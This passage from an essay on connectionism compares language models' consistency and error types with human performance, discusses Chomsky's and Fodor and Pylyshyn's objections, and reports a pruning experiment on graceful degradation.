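The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be consistent. About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its consistency rose from 55 to 98 per cent in mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 67 to 70 per cent in vision.

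Asking a model variants of a question tests something close to noise tolerance, while repeating the same question tests reliability, which none of the three tolerances covers. Many of the failures were mild. In 40 per cent of them, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, though a second AI judge put the figure at 32 per cent. In another 8 per cent, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. Hopfield's network makes a similar mistake when it turns an unfamiliar pattern into the nearest one it has stored.

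The exam did not test people for consistency, so it does not show that people are reliable where models are not. Four people answered one question from each family, once each, and were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the best models. If a person made independent errors at that rate, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be only 21 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because people's mistakes, like the models', are likely to cluster on certain questions. The selection of questions also affects the comparison, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved.

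The types of error are better evidence than the totals. Before the final selection, people did worst on mathematics and procedures, with 76 per cent correct, and best on vision, with 84 per cent. Models showed the reverse order, from 98 per cent on mathematics and procedures down to 83 per cent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The two groups answered partly different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Even so, the order should not be reversed if people and models work alike. A connectionist could answer that the difference reflects experience rather than architecture, because the models learned mostly from text, while people learn to see long before they can read.

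### What success is evidence for

Strohmaier notes in *LLMs and Human Cognition* that critics in the 1980s argued that networks could not in principle learn language. The fluency of language models counts heavily against that claim. Noam Chomsky now objects that these models learn impossible languages just as well as real ones, and so reveal nothing about human language. Fluency does not answer this objection, because a system that could learn anything would also be fluent, whether or not it learned as people do.

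Networks' success on hard tasks is weaker evidence for connectionism about minds if the same success would be likely even if minds worked differently. The same is true of their tolerance of damage. Chess programs, for example, beat people by searching through millions of positions, which is not how people think. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) maintains that the main 1988 objection, about the structure of thought, remains unanswered, although some cognitive scientists regard language models as the best current theories of language. *Language and Thought* (2025) accepts that nobody can dismiss connectionism any longer, but credits part of the models' success to natural language, which is itself a system of symbols. On that view, their success supports both connectionist and symbolic accounts of the mind.

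Graceful degradation was supposed to provide a clue to a system's inner workings that success cannot provide. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a pruning experiment on programming problems that a model had solved on every attempt, divided into two halves by the length of the model's original answers. After 30 per cent of the feed-forward parts were removed, the model still solved 65.0 per cent of the problems with shorter answers but only 29.9 per cent of those with longer ones. Each half had just 14 problems, and longer answers may simply go with harder problems. Even so, the model had scored perfectly on both halves before the damage, so success on a task does not show how a model will fail.
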